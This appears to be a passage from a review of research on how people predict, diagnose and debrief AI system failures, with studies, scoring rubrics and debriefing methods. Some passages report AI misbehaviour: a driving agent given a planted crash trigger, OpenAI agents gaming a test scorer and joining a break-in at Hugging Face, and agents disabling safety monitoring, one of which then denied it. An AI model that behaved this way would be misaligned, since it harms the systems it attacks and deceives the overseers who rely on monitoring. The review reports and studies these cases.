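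### How people generalise from one answer to another

People rarely have a record of a system's errors. They see it handle a few tasks and guess how it will do on others, often by reasoning as they would about a person. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but this isn't always true of an AI system.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used a trivia quiz to study how people estimate an AI system's performance. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions, and each set covered art history, video games, cities or maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. On average, those who never saw the real scores expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8.

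Two-thirds of the participants saw the real scores after each set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and changed only slowly after that. Even at the end, they estimated a strong AI system's score to be about 0.6 questions higher than a strong human player's, although the two had nearly the same accuracy.

Participants also expected the AI system to be about equally good at every topic, with much less variation than they expected from a person. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI systems to the human players topic by topic, so the systems were just as uneven as the people. When a weak AI system did worse than participants expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. The experiment took place in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots,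 and expectations may have changed since.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict which pairs would lead to one. People were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

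The study also explains how a better system can produce worse results. Suppose one system can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second system is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all maths and start giving it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will be right two-thirds of the time. The first system will be right every time if its user has learned to give it only arithmetic.

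To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with the beliefs people would probably form about them. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, it came last at 0.379, though the best model scored only 0.392. BERT estimated these beliefs from a survey about unnamed models, so nobody in the study misjudged GPT-4 itself. One example is easier to interpret than the scores. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question. Survey participants who saw the first answer had become more confident that the second would be right.

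### Teaching people where a system fails

If people generalise badly on their own, researchers can try telling them where a system goes wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined an approach with four stages:

1. Researchers run a model on a set of questions and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
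2. An automated method looks for patterns in the errors and describes them in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
3. Researchers turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and teach them to users with practice questions.
4. Researchers test whether the teaching worked.

The approach can succeed only if the errors form patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues proposed two measures for deciding this:

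coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose that the chatbot that got 20 of 100 questions wrong was asked 15 questions about statistics, and got nine wrong and six right. Statistics then has a coverage of 45% and an error ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 questions involved some kind of maths, and that the chatbot got 14 of them wrong and 36 right. Maths as a whole has a higher coverage of 70%, but an error ratio of only 0.39. A warning about all maths would cover more errors, but it would also steer people away from many correct answers.

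Stringham and colleagues treated a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of them wrong. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, labelled by the skill each one required, GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had five groups that met this threshold, and they contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Users of the better model would have less to learn, but what they learned would cover a much smaller share of its failures. If this trend continues, simple lists of weak subjects will become less useful as models improve.

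#### Why an earlier study found no benefit

Stringham and colleagues were trying to explain a disappointing result from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). That study used an algorithm to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI system too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. In each lesson, participants tried a case from one group and learned whether they and the AI system had got it right. They then read the description of the group, with advice on whether to rely on the system for such cases.

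Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the share of final decisions that people got right with the AI system's help. One task was spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. The other was answering questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together, no lessons | Together, after lessons |
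|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with the traffic-light photographs but not with the exam questions, most likely because the model was much more accurate than people on the exam questions. People were about as accurate as the AI system on the photographs, so someone who knew when to ignore it could often do better alone. But people who correctly suspected the model of being wrong on an exam question often didn't know the right answer either. Suppose a model gets two-thirds of the questions on a subject right, which puts the subject exactly at the 0.5 threshold. A person who would get half of them right alone will lose marks by following the advice to avoid the model.

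Mozannar and colleagues suggested another reason. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations stated that the question couldn't be answered from the information given. Participants could take that as a warning even without lessons. All participants, including those who had no lessons, also saw a card describing the AI system and its accuracy. The descriptions used in the lessons may also have been poor. When Stringham and colleagues tested the algorithm on known error patterns, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched the patterns. Simply giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

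#### The 2025 experiment

Stringham and colleagues argued that researchers should test whether people know when to avoid an AI model, rather than measure team accuracy. They gave 20 people 20 exam questions each. For each question, participants chose whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions. The participants then studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm had produced, and judged the same 20 questions again.

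Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants (p = .0009). The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.88, so the average gain was nearly as large as a typical difference between participants. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large.

The results varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths. But it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, from 50% to 8% on machine learning, from 50% to 31% on statistics and from 50% to 40% on anatomy. The descriptions covered none of these four subjects, and participants seem to have applied guidelines meant for other subjects. For example, they had learned that the model did well on sociology, and probably took moral scenarios to be similar. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the teaching, and on only three afterwards.

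The overall gain is hard to interpret. The experiment had no control group that judged the questions twice without teaching, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited through the researchers' network, and may have tried harder than strangers would. The researchers had first tried an online recruitment site, but stopped using it after many pilot participants wrote nonsense or misunderstood the task.

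A more serious problem is that five of the 20 questions could account for most or all of the average gain. These five matched none of the guidelines, and participants got them right by recognising that no guideline applied. Participants scored 0% on them before the teaching, when they hadn't seen any guidelines, and 63% afterwards. A rise of 63 points on a quarter of the test adds about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for the others. On the other 15 questions, the large gains in some subjects may have roughly cancelled out the large losses in others.

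A caption in the paper's appendix also describes participants as evaluated on whether they chose the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. If this applied to the whole test, the test measured how well people remembered and applied the guidelines, not how well they predicted the model's errors. The experiment gives good evidence that people can learn such guidelines in about an hour, but much weaker evidence that they became better at predicting failures. Stringham and colleagues are still right that team accuracy mixes two abilities. A repeat of the study could settle whether the lessons improve prediction by scoring people against the model's actual answers.

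### Learning a translation system by using it

People can also learn about a system's failures through practice. Han, Balepur and colleagues (*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) tested this with 45 people and Whisper, an OpenAI speech system that translated spoken French into written English.

Each participant worked through 16 short passages. For each one, they could hear the French, read the English translation sentence by sentence, and see a multiple-choice question about the passage. A separate AI system would answer the question using only the English text. Participants decided which sentences, if any, a professional should retranslate so that the system would answer correctly. Translation errors led the system to the wrong answer in 11 of the passages, and the other five needed no changes.

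A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence sent to the professional. In a four-sentence passage, for example, a correct answer earned nine points if the participant sent one sentence, six if they sent two, and none if they sent all four. Participants lost six points if they missed the harmful error and the system answered wrongly. They therefore scored best by having only the harmful errors fixed.

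Han and colleagues tracked how performance changed from one passage to the next. They also measured regret, the difference between the most points a participant could have earned and the points they did earn. Regret should fall as people get better at choosing the right sentences.

| French proficiency | Change in points per passage | Change in correct answers per passage | Change in regret per passage |
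|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.002 | +0.9 percentage points | +0.08 |
| Intermediate | +0.20 | +1.8 percentage points | −0.13 |
| Fluent | +0.16 | +1.6 percentage points | −0.09 |

People with intermediate or fluent French improved on all three measures. Those with basic French got more answers right as they went on, but only by sending more sentences to the professional, so they did not earn more points. Average final scores were 39 points for the basic group, 41 for the intermediate group and 57 for the fluent group. A person who never sent a sentence would have finished with −6. If every passage had four sentences and one harmful error, choosing two sentences at random each time would have earned about 30 points.

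The link with French comes partly from how the study grouped people. The researchers grouped people by how good they said their French was, then moved some up or down a group based on how well they rated other translations in four extra tasks. People who judged translations well were therefore more likely to end up in the fluent group, regardless of how good their French was.

#### The cues people used

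Participants learned most quickly from visible errors, such as incomplete or unnatural English, and from unclear audio or words that sound alike. Afterwards, they most often said they had learned to look for unnatural, word-for-word translation. They made less use of the topic, even though it was a strong clue. Most passages with harmful errors were about sport, and most good translations were about science.

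Highlighting likely errors in the English text led to the highest share of correct answers, 70%, compared with 65% for people with no extra help. But it led to the lowest average score, because people tended to send every highlighted sentence to the professional. Showing a written transcript of the French led to the highest average score and seemed to help the intermediate group most. Each combination of proficiency and type of help had only four to seven people, so these comparisons are tentative.

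#### Did they learn the system or the task?

Some of the improvement probably came from learning how the game worked. Over 16 passages, participants could discover that most translations contained a harmful error and that sending one or two sentences was usually worthwhile. The basic group seems to have learned roughly this. Regret fell in the other two groups, which suggests that they also got better at choosing the right sentences, because sending more sentences in general wouldn't explain the fall.

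Even this doesn't show that participants had learned about Whisper in particular. They could see each translation before deciding, so they were partly noticing errors, and awkward English is a warning sign with any translation system. Someone who knew Whisper's weaknesses could say, before seeing a translation, that it would probably struggle with a noisy recording about sport. Researchers could test which explanation is right by switching halfway through to a translation system with different weaknesses. People who had learned only how to play the game or the general signs of a bad translation should do about as well as before, while people who had learned Whisper's weaknesses should do worse for a while.

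### Surface cues and updates

A user who relies on a surface cue can score well even on a well-designed prediction test. Suppose that the chatbot with 20 errors in 100 questions has trouble with questions that require several steps of reasoning, and that these questions also tend to be long. A user notices only the length and flags the 30 longest questions, which include 16 of the errors. The hit rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 17.5%, and d' is about 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the first user.

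People may predict an AI system's failures from a cue, such as a question's length, when the actual cause is the number of steps the question needs. Researchers can detect this by adding questions for which the cue and the cause lead to different predictions, such as long questions that need only one step and short ones that need five. Participants who rely on length will flag the wrong questions. This works only for cues that the researchers thought of in advance, but asking participants why they flagged a question can help reveal others.

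A good score can also stop being valid when the system is updated. Suppose a new version of the chatbot reasons much better and gets only ten questions wrong, three of them among the 30 longest. If the user still flags those 30, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 30%, and d' falls to zero. The researchers' record of errors is also out of date, so they have to run the new version on every question before using the test again.

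## Tests of whether people can find and explain the cause of a failure

In a diagnosis test, unlike a prediction test, people see a system's failure and try to find and explain its cause. They often also see a record of what the system did beforehand. To mark their answers, researchers need an answer key that describes the failure and its cause.

### Drawing out people's mental models

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes that good explanations give users a good mental model of an AI system, which helps them trust it appropriately and use it well. To test this, researchers need to find out what a user's mental model contains. The 2023 revision, *Measures for explainable AI*, lists ten methods for doing so besides prediction. Retrospection, diagramming and self-explanation are probably the most useful for testing whether people understand failures.

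In retrospection, people describe their reasoning just after finishing a task, sometimes while watching a replay. Researchers use set questions to keep them on the subject. One example from the review is whether they can imagine circumstances in which the system might give wrong answers. This can reveal a lot, but researchers may then have hours of talk to transcribe and analyse.

In diagramming, people draw the parts of a system and label the links between them. A lawyer in Schwartz's position might have drawn an arrow from ChatGPT to a database of court decisions, which would have revealed his mistake. The sentence "ChatGPT found me some cases" would not have revealed it, because someone who understood how ChatGPT works could say the same thing.

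In self-explanation, people explain the system in their own words, as if teaching it to someone else. According to the review, explaining also improves their understanding, so the test changes what it measures. Researchers who use it before and after a lesson therefore need a second group that explains the system twice without having the lesson.

A quicker method, ShadowBox Lite, gives people an explanation of the failure and asks what is right and wrong with it. They then compare their list with an expert's. For the invented court cases, the explanation might be that ChatGPT had searched an out-of-date database. Finding a mistake in someone else's explanation is probably easier than producing a correct one, so a good score is weaker evidence that a person understands the failure.

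The review recommends using more than one method, because people can do well on one and badly on another. It cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not do better on a prediction task.

### Scoring answers in people's own words

*Measures for explainable AI* suggests breaking an expert's explanation into its component statements and counting how many of them appear in a participant's answer. Its example, an explanation of a car's cruise control, contains six statements, such as "Magnet is mounted on the drive shaft." Someone who gives three of the six scores 50%. The score measures how complete an answer is, but it counts every statement equally, and false statements that the participant adds don't lower it.

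A rubric, which sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark, can deal with both problems. Researchers could ask participants to read about Schwartz's session and say what went wrong, why, and where else they would expect the same problem, then score the answers for location, cause and scope.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Blames something else, such as the court's records | Says only that ChatGPT got it wrong | Says that ChatGPT made up cases when Schwartz asked for them |
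| Cause | Gives no cause or a false one, such as an old database | Says that ChatGPT didn't look the cases up | Adds that it composed text that was likely to follow |
| Scope | Expects no other problems | Expects other invented sources | Also expects false quotations from real sources, or false summaries of them |

One participant might write: "When he asked for more cases, ChatGPT made some up. It just writes whatever is likely to come next and never looked anything up. I expect the same with medical articles, but it should be fine for summarising a real case."

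This answer earns two points for location and two for cause. Scope is harder to score. The participant expects the chatbot to invent medical articles, which is worth one point, but also thinks summaries of real cases are safe, the same mistaken assumption the Delaware lawyer made. Raters might disagree about whether to give the point, so the rubric needs a rule for such answers. Giving no points for scope seems better, because anyone who acted on this belief could file a false summary. A follow-up question would help, because the belief is more reasonable if the participant meant pasting the whole decision into the chatbot first.

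Two people should score every answer independently, without knowing which group a participant was in. Researchers then check how often the raters agree. Simple percentages can be misleading, because raters who mark most answers wrong will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters mark the cause right or wrong in 50 answers. Each marks 40 of them wrong, and they disagree on eight. The observed disagreement is 16%, and chance alone would produce about 32%, so alpha is about 0.5 even though the raters agreed on 84% of the answers. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and a common convention asks for at least 0.8. A high alpha shows only that the scoring is reliable, because two raters who both believed that ChatGPT searches a database could agree perfectly while marking correct answers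 wrong.

### Planting a fault

Researchers can be surer of the correct answer if they create the failure themselves. In a seeded-fault design, they plant a fault, or select a failure whose cause they have already established, and ask people to find it. Researchers have also used known faults in the after-action review for AI (AAR/AI), a structured way of debriefing people about an AI agent's decisions. Three recent experiments show how much seeded-fault designs can reveal and how easily a test can measure something narrower than diagnosis.

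#### An agent that failed to make coffee

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an AI agent had failed to make coffee in a simple computer game. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. The researchers trained agents in a world where nothing was ever out of place. They then removed, moved or blocked one object and recorded what the agents did.

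Participants saw a video of each failure and four still images from it. 37 of them also saw a generated picture beside each image, showing how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the right action. The other 33 did not see these pictures. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases saying what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

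| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures helped significantly in every scenario, and the two groups took about the same time, at 3.6 and 3.7 minutes per scenario. Only one of the 33 people without pictures identified the unneeded object, and the overall average doesn't show how hard this was. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explainable AI, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend analysing questions individually because they can differ so much in difficulty.

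The pictures nearly gave participants the answer. If a generated picture contains a microwave and the real kitchen doesn't, the participant only has to spot the difference. Such pictures could be very useful to someone who wants to get the agent working again, but success with them doesn't show that people could diagnose the agent's next failure on their own. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by giving both groups a final scenario without pictures.

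The answer key also left out the underlying fault, and none of the other options mentioned it. A missing microwave triggered the failure, but the agent couldn't cope because Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained it without any changes. Participants explained their choices in a text box, but the researchers did not analyse those explanations, which might have shown whether anyone had identified the fault. People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the agent, even though it had failed in all four videos.

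#### A driving agent with a hidden trigger

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) planted a fault in an agent that drove a car on a simulated motorway. The agent drove normally until its car was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning.

Thirteen participants were told about the collisions, watched two videos, and suggested what might be triggering them. Eight then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips matching a request, such as those that start with the car in the second lane. The other five watched clips that an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important. An answer scored 3 for naming the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several guesses, 1 for being partly correct, and 0 for being unrelated.

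| | Average score before testing ideas | Average final score | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested clips (8 people) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Watched selected clips (5 people) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The people who could request clips improved, while those who couldn't got worse. But part of the decline may come from the scoring. Three of the five people who couldn't request clips began with a score of 2, which was no longer possible at the end because everyone had to choose one answer. One of those three chose correctly and two did not. With so few people, the difference between the groups could also easily be due to chance.

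The records of what people did are more informative than the scores. One participant who could request clips worked carefully to separate the cause from things that merely occurred alongside it. They first looked at cases where the car was in the second lane and above another car, then at cases where it was above another car in any lane. They also considered whether being in the second lane was enough on its own, and ruled that out. Three people in the other group abandoned the correct trigger for a broader, partly correct one, and several complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to test an idea.

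A second researcher coded events such as forming or rejecting a hypothesis in three of the 13 sessions, and inter-coder alpha was 0.93. This alpha does not cover the 0–3 scores, but those needed less judgement because Amitai and colleagues had planted the trigger themselves.

#### Explanations from a chatbot

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, separately scored prediction, understanding of the model and identification of its errors. Forty-two people estimated how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, with help from a statistical model. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on too little data, and it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Charts showed everyone how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's estimates. One group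 could also ask a chatbot about the model, while the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers.

Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then made estimates for new cases without help and answered eight questions about how the model behaved. In eight more questions, they had to pick the range of a factor, such as wind speed, in which the model was most wrong.

| | Chatbot | Written answers | Comparison |
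|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimates | 100.7 bicycles | 97.9 bicycles | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions on how the model behaved | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions on where it went wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues didn't expect a much larger sample to change this, but with 42 people, the results can't rule out that the chatbot had an advantage of around ten percentage points on the questions. The experiment also had no group without help, so it can't show whether the chatbot or the written answers helped at all.

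The separate scores are more informative than the comparison between the groups. Participants estimated demand better than the model did, but correctly identified where it went wrong only about a third of the time. Their estimates may have been better because they already knew that few people cycle in a gale. A researcher who looked only at those estimates could have concluded that participants understood the model's faults well.

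The answer key came from comparing the weakened model with one trained on the full data and counting the largest differences as errors. This is a reasonable method, but the model trained on the full data also makes mistakes, and the key would miss any error that both models shared.

All three experiments tested people on where or when a failure happens more than on why. Under the earlier rubric, participants could have scored well on location without earning full marks for cause. None of the experiments had a close equivalent of the rubric's question about scope. To test scope, Singh and colleagues could have asked participants whether the coffee-making agent would work in a new kitchen, and why.

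### Scoring a diagnosis by its consequences

Researchers can also score a diagnosis by acting on it and seeing whether the system then succeeds. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with AI agents that had failed at office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. Their method has four steps:

1. A diagnoser reads the full record of a failed task. It learns that the agent failed, but not why.
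2. It chooses one step in the record and proposes a different action.
3. The researchers restore the simulation to the moment before that step and carry out the new action. The same agent then finishes the task on its own, five times over.
4. They also run the agent five times from the same point with its original action, because it might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

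causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one task, the agent had sent a customer a missing or incomplete email about compensation. Seven diagnosers each proposed a new email and scored 80 points, because the agent then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five with the original email. Another diagnoser changed a refund one step earlier and scored −60, because the agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five runs with the original refund. Someone reading that diagnosis might still have found it sensible.

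All 13 diagnosers were language models rather than people. Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model scored 32.3. No two models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnoser found the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount could each make the task succeed, but only the first addresses the reason for the mistake. Causal repair is therefore a better measure of whether people can respond to a failure than of whether they can explain it.

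Being good at diagnosing failures afterwards doesn't guarantee being good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had some models watch the same tasks step by step, without knowing which would fail, and let each model intervene once. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 45.2 when diagnosing the failures afterwards but 30.6 when watching live. The other three models that did both showed no significant difference, and people might not show one either.

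#### What it would take to test people

The same scoring could work for people, but the tasks would need changes. An average record has 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words, so reading one could take someone most of an hour. The models also wrote their corrections as computer commands, using about 15 tools. People would need shorter records, some practice with the tools, and a menu of possible actions.

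Each person could diagnose only a few failures, so individual scores would be very uncertain. Researchers could give different failures to different people and compare groups, such as those who have and haven't taken a course on AI agents. The test would also need to separate knowledge of the agent from knowledge of the job. An experienced shop worker might see that a refund is wrong and correct it without any idea why the agent chose it. Asking participants to handle a few refunds themselves would help measure their knowledge of the job, and a written question about the cause would show what they understood about the failure beyond how to correct it.

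The failure must also be repeatable. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulation exactly, but nobody can rerun Schwartz's session on the 2023 version of ChatGPT with a different request. Many of the failures that people most want to understand happen once, in systems that outsiders can't restart.

### When there is no certain answer key

Outside the laboratory, a failure can have several causes, experts can disagree about them, and the developer may not know what happened. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were supposed to be working separately on a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated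 scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, so much material that its investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

A quiz that treated METR's conclusion as the only correct answer would overstate METR's certainty and leave out other contributing factors METR described. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and a shared software store allowed them to find one another. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI named four contributing patterns of behaviour, including persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend).

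Some of these explanations also go deeper than others. An impossible task helps explain why an agent looked for a way to cheat, but not why its training had left it willing to break into another company's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so the answer key for a test written soon after an incident may need to be revised.

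Sometimes even the developer has no satisfying explanation for a failure. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had later denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The tasks were routine coding (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI lacked a satisfying explanation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*, so anyone who confidently says the agents wanted to escape supervision is claiming to know more than the company does.

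Even with a complete record of a failure, the choice of answer key can change who does best. Canale and Soulis point out that when human annotators label the decisive step, another step that would have worked equally well counts as wrong. On average, two models chose the same step in the same failure only 62% of the time. GPT-6 Astra came eighth when the researchers scored the repairs, but would have come first if they had scored each model by whether it chose the step most other models chose. Several experts could write answer keys independently, much as survey researchers have experts check their scenarios, but their keys can't include a cause that nobody has found.

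Researchers can limit scoring to the facts that everyone accepts. For the monitoring case, these would include that the agents weakened the monitoring during coding tasks and that one agent denied doing so. Raters would rarely disagree about the answers. The objection is that the accepted facts mostly describe what happened, so the test would measure whether people had followed the news, not whether they could explain the failure.

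Another option is to accept several answers. Someone asked about the Hugging Face break-in could earn marks for naming the impossible tasks, the shared software store, or the attempt to learn about the scorer. This is fairer to people who have understood part of a complicated event. But with a long list of accepted answers, vague ones can earn marks too, such as "they were badly trained", which fits almost any failure. Someone who insists that one contributing cause was the only one can also get full marks. Raters can require specific answers and deduct marks for overstatement, but they then have to make more judgments on which they could disagree.

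Researchers can also give people credit for recognising uncertainty. A good answer about the monitoring case might say that the cause was unknown, suggest two possibilities, and describe evidence that would help decide between them. But people can easily learn to answer "nobody really knows" without understanding the failure. That would be a poor answer about the invented court cases, whose cause is fairly well understood.

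A test could discourage that stock answer by mixing failures with known and unknown causes. People who always said that nobody knows would lose marks on the seeded faults, and those who always gave a confident explanation would lose marks on cases like OpenAI's. To do well on both, people would have to judge how strong the evidence was in each case.

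## Debriefing people after a failure

Armies, hospitals and fire services often hold debriefings soon after an event, where they ask people to explain what went wrong. Researchers have adapted one kind, the after-action review, to help people examine an AI agent's decisions. People's answers can show how well they understand a failure. But a good debriefing also teaches them about the failure, so it can be hard to tell what they understood beforehand.

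### The after-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s and used it mainly to give soldiers feedback after training. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. A leader collects records of the exercise and opens the session by restating the objectives. The leader then asks open questions about what happened and encourages different points of view. The group agrees on a single account, discusses what went badly and how to improve, and makes a plan for future training.

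Most versions ask what was supposed to happen, what actually happened, why, and what to change. Taylor Sawyer and Shad Deering, who adapted the review for medical training, arranged the process in a sequence whose initials spell DEBRIEF:

- **D**efine the rules.
- **E**xplain the objectives.
- **B**enchmark performance, by saying what standard applies.
- **R**eview what was supposed to happen.
- **I**dentify what happened.
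- **E**xamine why.
- **F**ormalize learning, by agreeing on the lessons.

### Does debriefing work for people?

Guidance on debriefing from Australian Catholic University draws on two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The first, from 2013, covered 46 samples, 28 of them in medicine. It found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average (d = 0.67), or 21% without three unusually large results. The 25% refers to percentile rank, not a rise in scores. The average debriefed person did better than about 75% of people who had no debriefing, which is 25 percentage points above the 50% expected if debriefing made no difference.

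The second meta-analysis, by Keiser and Arthur (2021), covered 61 studies and found a larger average effect (d = 0.79). Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis's quality towards the lower end. Keiser and Arthur didn't analyse how much the results varied between studies, and their checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, were mixed. In *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, psychology students held debriefs on their group work over a semester, but their grades did not improve overall.

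Most of this evidence concerns performance rather than understanding, and a team can do better after a debriefing without being able to explain why. The 2013 analysis included only performance measures, such as simulator results, hospital records and supervisors' ratings. Effects were larger when people rated the performance (d = 1.07) than when researchers used objective measures (d = 0.58). QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary written for the US child welfare field, reports that Keiser and Arthur also included attitudes, knowledge and teamwork.

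Reviewing an AI agent's work also differs from reviewing one's own. A soldier who took a wrong turn can say what she was thinking, and she is the one who will act differently next time. People who review an agent's decision have to work out its reasons from records and explanations, and the agent usually learns nothing from their discussion. The results for human performance are therefore some reason to try debriefing with AI, but they can't show that it will improve people's understanding of an AI system.

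### The seven steps of AAR/AI

Dodge and colleagues adapted the DEBRIEF sequence into AAR/AI, a process in which one person, the assessor, judges an AI agent with a facilitator's help. They dropped benchmarking as a separate step and had the assessor draw lessons after each decision and again at the end.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an example that shows how the steps would apply to one failed decision. A user asked an agent to add only the new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. The agent read the existing reviews but then added every review it had been given, including those already in the spreadsheet.

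| Step | What the facilitator does or asks | What a good assessor might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | Explains the task and how the session will work | |
| 2. Explain the objective | Says that the agent should add only new reviews | |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | "What do you think should happen next?" | "It should compare the two lists and add only the missing reviews." |
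| 4. Identify what happened | "What actually happened?" | "It added all of them, so some now appear twice." |
| 5. Examine why | "Why do you think it happened?" | "It read the old reviews but never used them to filter the new ones." |
| 6. Learn from this decision | "What would you change? Would you let it make this decision for you?" | "I'd have it compare the lists first. Until then, I wouldn't let it update the spreadsheet." |
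| 7. Learn from all the decisions | "What went well, what didn't, and what should be different next time?" | "It can do each step but forget to use the result. I should check where one step depends on another." |

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. These steps correspond roughly to predicting, noticing, explaining and responding to a failure, so AAR/AI covers all four abilities more directly than most tests. The assessor answers step 3 before seeing the decision, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the failure was obvious. In step 5, Dodge and colleagues asked for the assessor's own explanation before showing the agent's.

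The wording of step 3 is less helpful for measurement because "What do you think should happen?" could mean what the agent ought to do or what it is likely to do. An assessor who expected the agent to add duplicates might still describe the correct behaviour. Researchers who want to measure prediction should ask the two questions separately.

Dodge and colleagues first tried AAR/AI with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not taken an AI class. Each student watched an agent play a game based on *StarCraft II* and reviewed every third decision with a researcher. Many said the process kept their thinking organised. Only one said it didn't help, because they already knew such games well enough to understand the agent.

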